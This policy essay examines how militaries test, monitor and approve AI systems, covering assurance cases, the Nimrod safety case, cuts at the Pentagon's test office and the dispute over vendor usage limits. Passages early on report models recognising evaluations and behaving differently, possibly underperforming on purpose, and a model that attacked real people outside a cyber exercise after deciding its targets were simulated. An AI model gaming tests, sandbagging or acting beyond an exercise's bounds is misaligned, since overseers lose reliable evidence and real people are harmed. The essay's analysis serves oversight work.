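Unlike a vehicle detector, a general-purpose model can recognise when it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, lists this among several obstacles to overseeing AI. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may not reflect how it behaves outside tests.

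Good tests also become less useful as models get better at recognizing them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says that this ability grows with each generation of models. Stronger models more easily notice invented data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, or an obstacle that looks designed to provoke a reaction. A new model may therefore recognize a test range as artificial even if its predecessor did not.

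Models can behave worse in tests than in use, though the more obvious fear is the reverse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did, and it did better when given the right objective than a wrong one. Models succeeded in 61% of the runs in which they worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% of those in which they guessed that they should resist malicious instructions.

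The test and real situations matched only approximately, and the result comes from only six models, all from one company. Still, it makes the problem harder for military testers, because they can't correct for test recognition by lowering every score a little. Suppose they give the convoy agent a record with a warning that the record is ten years old. If the agent takes the warning for an enemy trick, it may ignore the warning and fail, even though it would have respected the same warning in ordinary use. Another agent might do better in the test than in ordinary use. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report also raises the possibility that a model might deliberately underperform in a test of its abilities.

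Models can also mistake real life for a test. During a British cyber evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good reason, that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies gave similar results. An agent trained on hundreds of simulated villages could conceivably mistake a real one for a simulation.

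More realistic tests help. Anthropic builds some of its scenarios from records of real internal use, and an armed force could do the same with recorded missions. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests with real use is probably even more valuable, because it measures the gap between the two without requiring testers to fool the model. To make that comparison, a force would have to field the system first, at least on a small scale, and keep good logs.

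### Repeating the test

Testers can recover a good deal of confidence in a changing system, but they need a programme of tests instead of a single test. For the convoy agent, they could begin with 200 recorded searches with known convoy locations, and run each search ten times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. They should then report the spread of results as well as the average.

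Suppose two agents are tested on 200 searches for a convoy, and both find it in 90% of runs. The first always succeeds in 180 of the searches and always fails in the other 20, all of which are in forest. The second fails at random in about one of every ten attempts at any search. If each search were run only once, the agents would look the same. After ten runs of each, a commander would know to keep the first agent out of forests, and that no limit on terrain would help with the second. Some developers don't repeat their runs. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven of which reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs.

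Someone also has to score the 2,000 runs, which would take an officer more than 300 hours at ten minutes each. Checking only the final list isn't enough, because an agent can reach the right answer after consulting a source it had no permission to use. Testers can have another model read the logs, but in the first benchmark to compare such AI judges with expert annotation, none did well on every kind of task. Changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by as much as 90%. Officers should therefore check a sample themselves and give more weight to what the agent did than to its explanation.

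When the vendor releases a new model, testers run a regression test, repeating the same searches to check whether the update has broken something that used to work. Suppose the old version succeeded in 180 of 200 searches and the new one succeeds in 184, with each version running each search once. Ten searches that used to succeed could now fail despite the higher total, but those failures could also be due to chance. If every search has a 90% chance of success, running the old version twice would produce about 18 searches that succeed the first time and fail the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 85%, testers need nearly 700 independent runs of each version. A computer can complete these overnight in simulation, but a unit on exercise can't. Testers also need to add new searches at each update, because developers who keep seeing the same ones will start to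 build for them.

The next step is staged fielding. For the first month, the agent might work in the background, drafting lists that nobody acts on, while staff do the job as before and compare the results. If it makes 20 recommendations a day and none contains a grave error, the upper limit on the rate of such errors is about 0.5%, assuming the recommendations are independent. One unit might then use the agent for another month before the rest of the force does. These two months would take up most of the life of a model that the vendor will replace after three. The Pentagon's order to deploy new models within 30 days of release would leave even less time. A force could save some time by keeping the old version in use while the new one runs in the background.

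Once the agent is in service, monitors should watch how it behaves as well as what data it receives. They can record which tools it uses, which sources it consults and how often officers reject its advice. To see the effect of memory, a force could also keep a frozen copy of the agent from the day of approval and regularly give both versions the same live inputs. If their outputs start to differ, something in the fielded agent's experience has changed it. The change may be an improvement, such as having learned that the enemy parks along walls, so a person has to review the cases where the outputs differ. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make. It also requires the right to keep running the old model after the vendor withdraws it.

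Monitoring is useful only if somebody has decided in advance what result will trigger another test. Some triggers are easy to define, such as a new model, tool or theatre of war, but changes in behaviour are harder to define. Suppose officers check 100 of the agent's recommendations each week, and 10% are normally wrong. If 15 or more errors in a week trigger a retest, the force will have about four false alarms a year, and if the true error rate doubles, it will have a 92% chance of detecting the change within a week. Raising the trigger to 20 errors almost eliminates false alarms, but reduces the chance of detecting the doubling in the first week to 54%. A monitor whose baseline is continually updated can miss a slow decline. Richard and colleagues call the choice of thresholds a primary unresolved issue.

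During the new tests, the force could restrict the agent to jobs where mistakes are easy to catch. It can also put some limits in ordinary code outside the model. A check that blocks any request to send a drone beyond the approved area will keep working when the vendor replaces the model, and testers don't need to retest it unless somebody changes the code or its connections.

### One signature for many versions

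An official who approves the convoy agent relies on a description and tests of one version of it at one time. The approval stays in force even after the agent has filled its memory with a month of notes. It can therefore go out of date just as a test score can, and probably with less warning, since nobody retests an approval.

Rules that require a new review after a major change only partly solve this, because someone has to notice the change and declare it. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, several allies connect their agents to a shared coalition system. When another country joins, it brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authority, and the approved list of connections is immediately out of date. The engineers may treat this as a routine technical step, although it affects which government is responsible for what.

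*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* found that the Pentagon's rules for buying software give weak or no direction on when to retrain a model, how to trace its versions and how to manage a decline in performance, though supplementary guidance fills some of the gaps. Security approval to run a system on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks, and a vendor that releases a model every three months would produce four to six versions in that time. Congress has since put continuous authorisation into law.

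Some rules still work after the model changes. A requirement that an analyst confirm every vehicle from a second source applies equally to any version of the agent, although the analyst may still have habits suited to the old one. Approvals that depend on performance need renewing. American regulators let a medical device manufacturer submit a plan that describes certain future changes and how it will test them, so that it can make those changes without a new application each time. A similar plan for the convoy agent might allow updates that pass the test of 200 searches, but require a new signature before the agent gains another tool or starts sharing its memory with a second unit.

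## Joining test results to rules in an assurance case

A plan can join a rule to a measurement, for example by letting developers update the convoy agent only if the new version passes 200 test searches. An assurance case does the same for a whole system. It consists of a claim about the system, evidence for the claim, and an argument that the evidence supports it. Because the evidence can be a test score, a lawyer's opinion or a targeting rule, the assurance case is the main proposal for combining testing with doctrine and process.

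Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. The idea spread in Britain after explosions and fires destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha in July 1988, killing 167 people. Older safety rules had mostly told companies which precautions to take. After a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, regulations adopted in 1992 required offshore operators to show how they controlled the risks of their own platforms.

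British military aviation now works in a similar way. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It compares the writer of a safety case to a defence lawyer, who can't win by handing the jury a box of documents and must explain what they prove. The big difference is that a court presumes a defendant innocent, but nobody should presume a system safe.

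### From the range to the field

The argument is usually the weakest part of an assurance case. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whose work the British manual draws on, observed that people often neglect it and concentrate on the evidence. Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI agents, which weaken eight assumptions that testers rely on to predict behaviour in use. The vehicle detector has a simpler version of this problem.

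Suppose, again with invented figures, that testers fly an improved detector over open country by day and it finds 285 of 300 military vehicles, or 95%. Allowing for chance, its true detection rate on that range is probably at least 92%. The targeting cell needs 90%, so the programme office writes "the detector will find at least 90% of enemy vehicles" and attaches the test report as proof.

However, none of the vehicles on the range was under a net. If the enemy nets a fifth of its vehicles and the detector finds only half of those, the detector will find 86% of vehicles overall, and the claim will be false even though the test report is accurate.

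With these figures, the detector reaches 90% only if the enemy covers no more than one vehicle in nine with camouflage nets. The argument always depended on this premise, but nobody had written it down. Once it is written down, intelligence staff can try to check it, though they will probably undercount netted vehicles because nets hide them from people too.

The British policy *JSP 936 Pt 1* (2024) requires projects to analyse, understand and mitigate any differences between the system they tested and the one that troops will use. Without such a rule, a list of differences between the test range and war may not get the author, budget and deadline that a test report has.

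### A small case for the detector

The top claim is that the detector is acceptable for proposing military vehicles to an analyst in open terrain by day. These limits make the claim easier to support, because the detector only proposes vehicles and doesn't have to work in towns, forests or darkness. The programme office would have to define "open terrain", for instance as ground at least 500 metres from any house.

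| Claim | Support | Remaining uncertainty | Expires | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 90% of vehicles and draws no more than two false boxes an hour | Tests: 285 of 300 vehicles found, 120 false boxes in 100 hours | Enemy vehicles may look different from those on the range | When the model or camera changes, or the unit moves to new terrain | Head of testing |
| The enemy nets no more than one vehicle in nine | None | The true share is unknown | After 30 days, or when troops report more nets | Cell's intelligence officer |
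| Analysts reject at least 45% of false boxes | Tests: 60% of planted errors rejected | The rate may fall as analysts get used to the detector | After three months, or when analysts get more screens to watch | Unit's training officer |
| Troops use the boxes lawfully | Process: legal review. Doctrine: second source and no-strike check for every vehicle | Tired crews may skip a check | When the area or the rules of engagement change | Unit commander |
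| Staff will notice if the detector gets worse | Process: a signed monitoring plan. No evidence that the plan works | Nobody has tried the plan | After one missed monthly check | Monitoring officer |

The third claim is deliberately lower than the 60% in the test because, with only twenty analysts, the true rate could be as low as 47%.

Two lines of the assurance case lack the support they need, and the official who has to approve the detector can see which ones. Testers could spend a week flying over netted vehicles, which might improve the estimate of how much nets reduce the detector's performance but would not show how many nets the enemy uses. The official could also limit the detector to areas where troops have recently seen the enemy's vehicles up close, or accept the risk in writing.

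The monitoring plan is easier to check. Testers could secretly blur the video on a training flight and see whether the staff notice the drop in detections. This would test a process, and if the staff noticed nothing, the signed plan would be very little evidence that the monitoring works.

Richard and colleagues recommend expiry conditions and assigned owners for uncertainty that testing can't remove. An expiry condition has no effect unless it triggers some action. Here, analysts might go back to searching the video themselves until the owner renews the claim, so the owner needs the power to stop the detector. A real case would also put a person's name beside each job title and update it when that person is posted elsewhere.

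The top claim could be false even if all five lines were true, because nobody has listed the possibility that an enemy tampers with the video link.

### American and British versions

Omissions like that are one reason the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office worked with two research organisations, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, on a common framework. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how separate reviews can miss the same weakness. Security testers may look for familiar software flaws without trying altered images on the model. A safety board may confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without asking whether such images could make it move dangerously. Both groups could then approve a robot that is still easy to fool.

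The framework puts evidence on performance, safety, security and law into one case. The top claim for every system is that, within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life. In the first of three phases, the detector's programme office would describe the job and foreseeable misuse, write the claims, and decide what evidence would support them and how reviewers will decide whether to accept the case. Doing this before the tests makes it harder to select only the favourable evidence. The office would then test, fix and retest the detector until the reviewers accept the case. After fielding, it would monitor the detector, keep track of versions, and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes.

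Kapusta and colleagues expect this to speed up fielding, because developers currently repeat tests or write slightly different reports for parallel offices. That is plausible, but their paper is a proposal and reports no trial results. They conclude that programmes need more detail before applying the proposal.

The framework doesn't set an acceptable level of performance or risk, or prescribe who does what. Developers establish the criteria that others use to express their confidence. The detector's programme office could require it to detect 80% of vehicles instead of 90%, and the case would still follow the framework if the right people accepted it. This flexibility is hard to avoid in a document that covers both logistics software and weapons. It also means that a commander learns little from the phrase "an assured system" without the numbers.

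In Britain, military aircraft must have a safety case. Under the manual, a senior official owns it during development, and the senior officer responsible for operating the aircraft takes over when it enters service. The Military Aviation Authority, which is organisationally separate from both, regulates them. It refuses to provide a template, because people could fill one in without thinking. It also wants a preliminary case while the design can still change, because the only remedies for a hazard found later may be expensive redesign or limits on how crews can fly.

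The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, extended this practice to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). The notice says developers should include the risks of AI in the safety case, along with the uncertainty in any attempt to quantify them. It calls testing in every foreseeable condition infeasible and "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". It recommends that early systems use models that stay fixed after training, and conventionally built software that limits what the AI can do.

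This is one of the better arguments for process, especially when failures must be too rare for any feasible number of trials to measure. But the notice is mainly about AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, and the detector only draws boxes. The drone could have an excellent case that it won't fall on anyone, without any evidence that it can tell a farm lorry from a missile launcher. JSP 936 is broader and requires projects to define the conditions in which an AI system has performed acceptably, and to monitor whether the system is still operating in them.

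### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known British military safety case was a failure. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer had finished the Nimrod's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

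The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists some of the errors in the safety case. According to the case, the part of the aircraft that burned had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had none. The case also stated that the hot pipe was used only during engine start, although crews routinely used it in flight. The contractor's reports left 40% of the hazards open.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), by then a judge, told the nuclear industry that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. Their writers set out to show that equipment was safe instead of asking why it might not be. People assumed the Nimrod aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Nobody at its home base had helped to write its safety case, and few people there knew it existed.

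A detector's developers could easily make the same mistake. A team that has spent three years on the software will find it natural to collect the good scores and describe the bad ones as unrepresentative.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", having the armed forces write them instead of contractors, and giving front-line crews and maintainers a major role. Another remedy is to have the writer answer defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. A defeater for the first claim about the detector might be that it misses vehicles parked against walls. The soldiers who hid the trucks from the drone during trials would be well suited to writing defeaters.

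In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) hold that defeaters have long answered the charge that assurance cases suffer from confirmation bias. That is too optimistic, since a team can write weak defeaters as easily as weak claims, and independent scrutiny of the Nimrod case failed too. The better defence of assurance cases is that a specific false claim is easy to check. If anyone had shown the Nimrod case to a mechanic, the mechanic could have looked for the fire-suppression system and found that it wasn't there.

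### False precision and cost

The Nimrod safety case gave the chance of a fuel-coupling leak as once in a million flying hours, or about 114 years of non-stop flight by one aircraft. By 2006 the working fleet was having roughly one such leak a fortnight. Maintenance records would have shown that the estimate was much too low, even though it looked like the result of careful analysis.

It is easy to make a similar mistake in the detector's case. An analyst who receives 1.2 false boxes an hour and misses 40% of them passes on about one every two hours. If the second source wrongly confirms 5% of those, the cell proposes a wrong vehicle to the commander about once every 42 hours. But suppose the false boxes arrive at 1.4 an hour, analysts miss 53%, and the lorries that fool the detector also fool the second source half the time. The cell then proposes a wrong vehicle every 2.7 hours. The first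 two changes are within the tests' margin of error, and the third is a guess, because nobody has measured it. An honest case would give both figures and explain that most of the difference comes from the second source, which is the obvious thing to test next.

Cost is a fair objection too. The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave complained of consultants who produced bulky paperwork partly to justify their invoices, and of safety argument diagrams yards long. He wanted short cases, in proportion to the risk. For a detector that only proposes vehicles, a table and a few pages of explanation with references to the test reports might be enough.

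Keeping the case current may take more work than writing it. If the developers update the detector every three months, someone has to review the case four times a year. A clear structure reduces that work by showing which claims each change affects. Staff review the claims about the detector's errors and the analysts' ability to catch them when the model changes, and the claim about lawful use when the no-strike procedure changes. With a 500-page report in which nobody can tell which conclusions depend on which tests, they might have to start again each time.

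### How safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, make a more fundamental objection. They argue that AI companies have taken over the decision about how much risk is acceptable, using a supposed arms race with China to justify lower standards for defence AI. A safety case is meant to show that a system meets an existing threshold of acceptable risk. For nuclear power and other dangerous technologies, elected representatives, regulators and experts worked out those thresholds. Engineers estimated the risks, but did not decide alone how many deaths were acceptable.

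They also accuse the companies of using safety engineering terms but changing their meaning. Their example is a Google DeepMind framework that described a safety case as a source of targets. In established practice, the target is set first, and the case shows whether the system meets it. They add that nobody can verify a claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" until someone defines the term and sets a probability.

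For comparison, the paper includes a standard engineering scale of safety integrity levels. At the lowest level, a safety function may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%. Showing that a function meets the highest level by testing alone would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. The scale is meant for functions that must act when danger arises, such as an emergency shut-off. It would therefore suit the code that blocks any box outside the approved area, but it doesn't fit the detector well.

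Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold for defence AI, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. British policy is more open to the comparison. *JSP 936 Pt 1* tells projects to consider the existing performance targets of whatever the AI replaces, including human decision-making, and allows them to show that the AI is at least equivalent overall. A commander who would otherwise rely on tired analysts has good reason to want that comparison. But it can hide how far an error spreads, since one analyst's mistake affects one screen, while a blind spot in the detector affects every drone that carries it.

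The criticism that defence AI is escaping established standards applies more to general-purpose models than to autonomous weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied such models, for evaluating general capabilities instead of starting from traditional safety practice. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing also left these models out. But a directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and the British regulator still applies its core safety principles to aircraft that use AI. Models have improved enormously since Khlaaf and Myers West's paper appeared in April 2025, so its doubts about their abilities are much less convincing now, but that improvement doesn't determine who should choose the threshold.

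People who want to field AI faster may be right that delay also leads to deaths, and that a threshold copied from nuclear power makes little sense in a war. But these are arguments for a different threshold, and the people who make them should be willing to state one. For the detector, the missing threshold is the number of wrongly proposed vehicles a commander should accept.

### Evidence that safety cases work

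Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He had studied a very badly used one in an inquiry, so his support carries some weight, but it is expert testimony, not a measurement of accident rates. At the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, a senior railway inspector described using outside consultants to produce safety cases as "completely ineffective". Executives said they were surprised by how much their employees contributed to writing them.

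British military aviation has a mixed record with safety cases. Years after the Nimrod review, the Military Aviation Authority reported that its audits had found that how to develop and use robust safety cases was poorly understood, especially when the forces were buying new aircraft. It also found that cases too often collected evidence without clearly linking it to the claim. These findings concern the quality of the cases, so they are weak evidence on whether good ones prevent accidents.

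Accident statistics would be hard to interpret even with good records. Governments tend to introduce safety cases after a disaster, when companies are also replacing equipment, retraining staff and paying more attention to safety. A fall in accidents could come from any of these changes.

In a smaller experiment, an armed force could give two groups of reviewers the same test reports, legal opinion and targeting rules for the detector, and add a written assurance case for only one group. The organisers would plant a dozen errors in the shared documents, such as a test on the wrong version of the model or a safeguard that doesn't exist, and repeat the errors in the case. They could then count the errors each group found and check whether a convincing argument led the group with the case to miss more.

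## Who tests, who decides and who sees the results

In the detector's assurance case, the head of testing is responsible for the claim that the detector finds at least 90% of vehicles. The head of testing's employer may have a stake in the result. If the employer is the company that makes the detector, a bad score could lose it a sale. If it is the programme office, a bad score could mean a missed deadline. A separate test organisation has much less to lose. A score of 285 out of 300 therefore deserves more trust when it comes from a separate test organisation, even if all the testers are honest.

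### Ten test sets and one brochure

Suppose the detector really finds 85% of vehicles, and the company tries it on ten sets of 100 pictures. The scores will differ by chance, and the best of the ten will typically be about 90%. If the company prints only that score in its brochure, the figure is accurate but misleading. The company may do this in good faith, because engineers can easily persuade themselves that the highest score came from the most realistic pictures.

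Vendor benchmarks are useful. They cost the buyer little, the vendor knows its product best, and a buyer can safely reject a detector that does badly even on pictures its maker chose. A good score is much weaker evidence unless the buyer can also see the vendor's other test results.

The Pentagon relies on such benchmarks for general-purpose models. War on the Rocks calls this "rent-a-bench" because the department does not own the test methods and equipment it would need for independent oversight. In May 2026 the department went from one approved supplier of leading models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without expanding its evaluation staff or equipment to match. If each supplier chooses its own benchmarks, officials can't rank the eight suppliers.

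A programme office can design a better test, since it knows what the targeting cell needs and can keep the test pictures from the company. But its manager has promised a working detector by a set date. Without falsifying anything, the manager can make the test easier by booking the range for June instead of January, or by leaving out the opposing force to save money. Congress has distrusted this arrangement before. According to Military Times, it put DOT&E in charge of live-fire tests in 1986, after allegations that the Army had misled members about how well the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, performed.

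The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is separate from the programmes it judges. For weapons on its oversight list, it approves the plans for operational tests and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. The services' own test agencies usually carry out the tests. DOT&E has no veto, so its influence depends on who reads its reports. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in 1985, but he might well have kept buying it if he had seen only the Army's more favourable evaluation.

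Independent testers can be biased too. People blame them for passing a weapon that fails, but hardly anyone notices if they delay a good one for a year, so they have some reason to ask for one more test. They also know less than the engineers about a model's weaknesses. The best way to test the detector would probably be to use what its developers know about its weaknesses, but have people who gain nothing from a pass choose the conditions and write the report.

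### The cuts at DOT&E

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. According to Military Times (2026), his memo projected savings of $300 million a year and said the change would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. By September 2025 staffing had partly recovered to 45 positions.

The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left the list for reasons such as finished testing, cancellation or a merger with another programme. In other cases, DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Those decisions may reflect sound judgments that the programmes were low-risk, or they may reflect a shortage of staff to oversee them.

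The workload still rose, from about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts to almost four with 45 posts. This measure is rough because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military officers. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), officials who assess individual programmes reported having to take on more of them, or ones in unfamiliar fields. The office was short of expertise in electronic warfare, for example, which includes the jamming that autonomous drones are supposed to survive. A halt to a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

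The most important gap for AI may be in rapid fielding. The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" lets programmes skip many of the usual steps so that they can produce a prototype or field equipment within about five years. Although DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these programmes, its oversight list in February 2026 included only 15 of about 110. The programmes fall outside the office's formal mandate, and its staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid tests the law would otherwise require. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of such programmes.

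GAO found an increased risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it found no confirmed case. That is only mildly reassuring, because many of the people who would have documented one have left. Capaccio reported that lawmakers from both chambers backed the office in a non-binding statement accompanying an $839 billion defence spending bill, citing its value in preventing the "catastrophic failure" of weapons. The projected savings are about 0.04% of the bill's total.

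### Test reports behind a login

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a military identity card, which the Pentagon issues only after an FBI background check. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences and infrastructure.

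The worry is reasonable in principle. One report might mention that a drone performs poorly in snow, another that its navigation drifts under jamming, and a third which bases have received it. Foreign analysts could always have combined these details, but with AI they could do it for every weapon in 25 years of reports.

Keeping information from foreign governments is a poor reason to remove the old reports, because those governments have had years to download them. POGO (2026) found that on 17 August the files were still on the same website and only the links were gone. POGO has since posted its own copies. It also says the removal appears to be illegal, because one law requires an annual report that can be distributed without controls, and another requires the Pentagon to make its reports to Congress public.

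In future reports, DOT&E could publish its overall judgment and put the details in a classified version. For example, it could publish that the detector is "not effective in winter", which is what taxpayers need to know and little more than an enemy could guess. It could classify the finding that the detector misses trucks parked within two metres of a wall, because an enemy could use that to hide its trucks.

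Restricting the reports also weakens oversight by Congress, even if members still receive copies. Members rely on journalists, engineers and former testers to notice what matters in a long technical document, and most of those people can no longer read the reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to respond to their concerns by 26 August. Earlier in 2026, defence officials also blocked the public release of GAO's annual F-35 report for the first time in more than 20 years.

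### The case for speed

People who want to field AI faster usually object to the delay that testing causes, and argue that testers tend not to count the harm done by waiting. In the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth said that month that barriers in areas such as testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

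The strategy requires the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for new models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and makes that a primary criterion for buying them. It lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" and creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't waive the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons. But most AI-specific rules are in manuals, memos and directives, so the board could apparently waive much of the Pentagon's manual on testing AI.

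The strategy also argues that people learn about AI tools faster by using them than by reviewing them. It calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try AI tools, send comments within days, and receive updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Project Agincourt takes a similar approach to autonomous weapons. The argument is strongest for models that vendors replace every few months.

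Delaying a system for more testing can be riskier than fielding it. Suppose drone attacks on a base kill two soldiers a month, and a new interceptor would prevent half of those deaths. If the commander waits three months for more tests, three soldiers would die whom the interceptor would have saved. The tests might reveal a fault that would otherwise kill 20 people, perhaps by causing the interceptor to shoot down a friendly helicopter. If the chance that they will find such a fault is 10%, testing saves two lives on average, and the commander should field the interceptor now. If the chance is 30%, testing saves six, and the commander should wait. Supporters of speed are right to count delay as a risk, but the commander also needs a decent estimate of the chance of a serious fault, which has to come from earlier tests or from somebody with no stake in the answer.

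The case for moving quickly is especially strong for the equipment covered by Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026, which defends people who may already be under attack. A spokesperson said the counter-drone task force would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Under the memo, officials must reuse relevant test results from other services and give interim approval when testing points to low or manageable risk.

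Tests are still required, because interim approval depends on them. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, also rules out compromising anyone's safety. Reusing results saves time and loses nothing if the conditions match. But conditions may differ even when the threat is the same. For example, a jammer that worked in an empty desert could behave quite differently in a port full of radios.

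The memo makes it easier to approve equipment than to refuse it. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, while an official who approves one apparently does not have to. Requiring a short written reason for either decision would fix this and take little time.

Delay usually does less harm with language models than with interceptors. A base without an interceptor may have no other way to stop a drone, but a planning staff waiting for the newest model can keep using the previous one. During another month of testing, the staff goes without only the new model's improvements, though these can be large when models are advancing quickly.

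Learning from use also requires the right measurements. Under the strategy, figures on usage and mission impact should largely determine which AI tools keep their funding. Usage is easy to count, but it can be high even when analysts accept every box the detector draws without looking. Mission impact is a better measure, if somebody outside the project judges it. The strategy's priority projects were due to hold their first demonstrations by July 2026, and War on the Rocks reported in August that the Pentagon had missed that deadline.

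The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gives testing more weight than the January strategy does. Besides ordering standard test methods, the White House makes assurance one of the memorandum's four pillars and calls for a national-security test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. (War on the Rocks attributes the 30-day deadline for new models to this memorandum, but it comes from the January strategy.)

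The memorandum does not assign an independent office to run the tests. DOT&E is short of staff, and so is the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, as GAO's October report found. Even with good standard methods, programme offices could end up evaluating their own systems.

### The former test directors' reply

Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, two former directors of DOT&E, answered the case for speed in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), a few months after the cuts. They agree that the old approach of huge trials followed by months of fixes is too slow. They want more automation and simulation, and they want testers to check each update as developers make it. But they warn that cutting experienced testers before the automated tools are reliable could leave the Pentagon without either.

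They worry most that an impressive demonstration or a contractor's glowing report will make a weapon look ready when it isn't. They say independent tests have repeatedly found critical flaws that others missed. Without those tests, troops may discover the flaws in combat.

They also argue that less testing can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to use a system whose limits they don't know. The evidence for this is mixed. The West Point cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. But some Centcom staff reportedly relied too heavily on Maven in the war with Iran, although its last public accuracy score was two years old and well below human analysts' score. People under pressure may use whatever they have. In that case, cutting tests leads to misplaced trust instead of slow adoption. Schmidt and Guertin also recognise this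 danger.

Two people who ran the test office want to rebuild it, as one would expect. But they are close to their opponents on learning from use, since they would let front-line units act as test beds, provided the trials are controlled and reversible. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who judges the results and whether a unit can go back to its old equipment if the results are bad.

### Limits that a vendor builds in

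A company that trains a model also shapes what the model will refuse to do. The January strategy calls for models without usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications" and for contracts that allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the company argued that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely on their own. The Pentagon argued that private companies should not dictate how the military operates, and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

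Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude not to perform work the contract allowed.

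The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court considered it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

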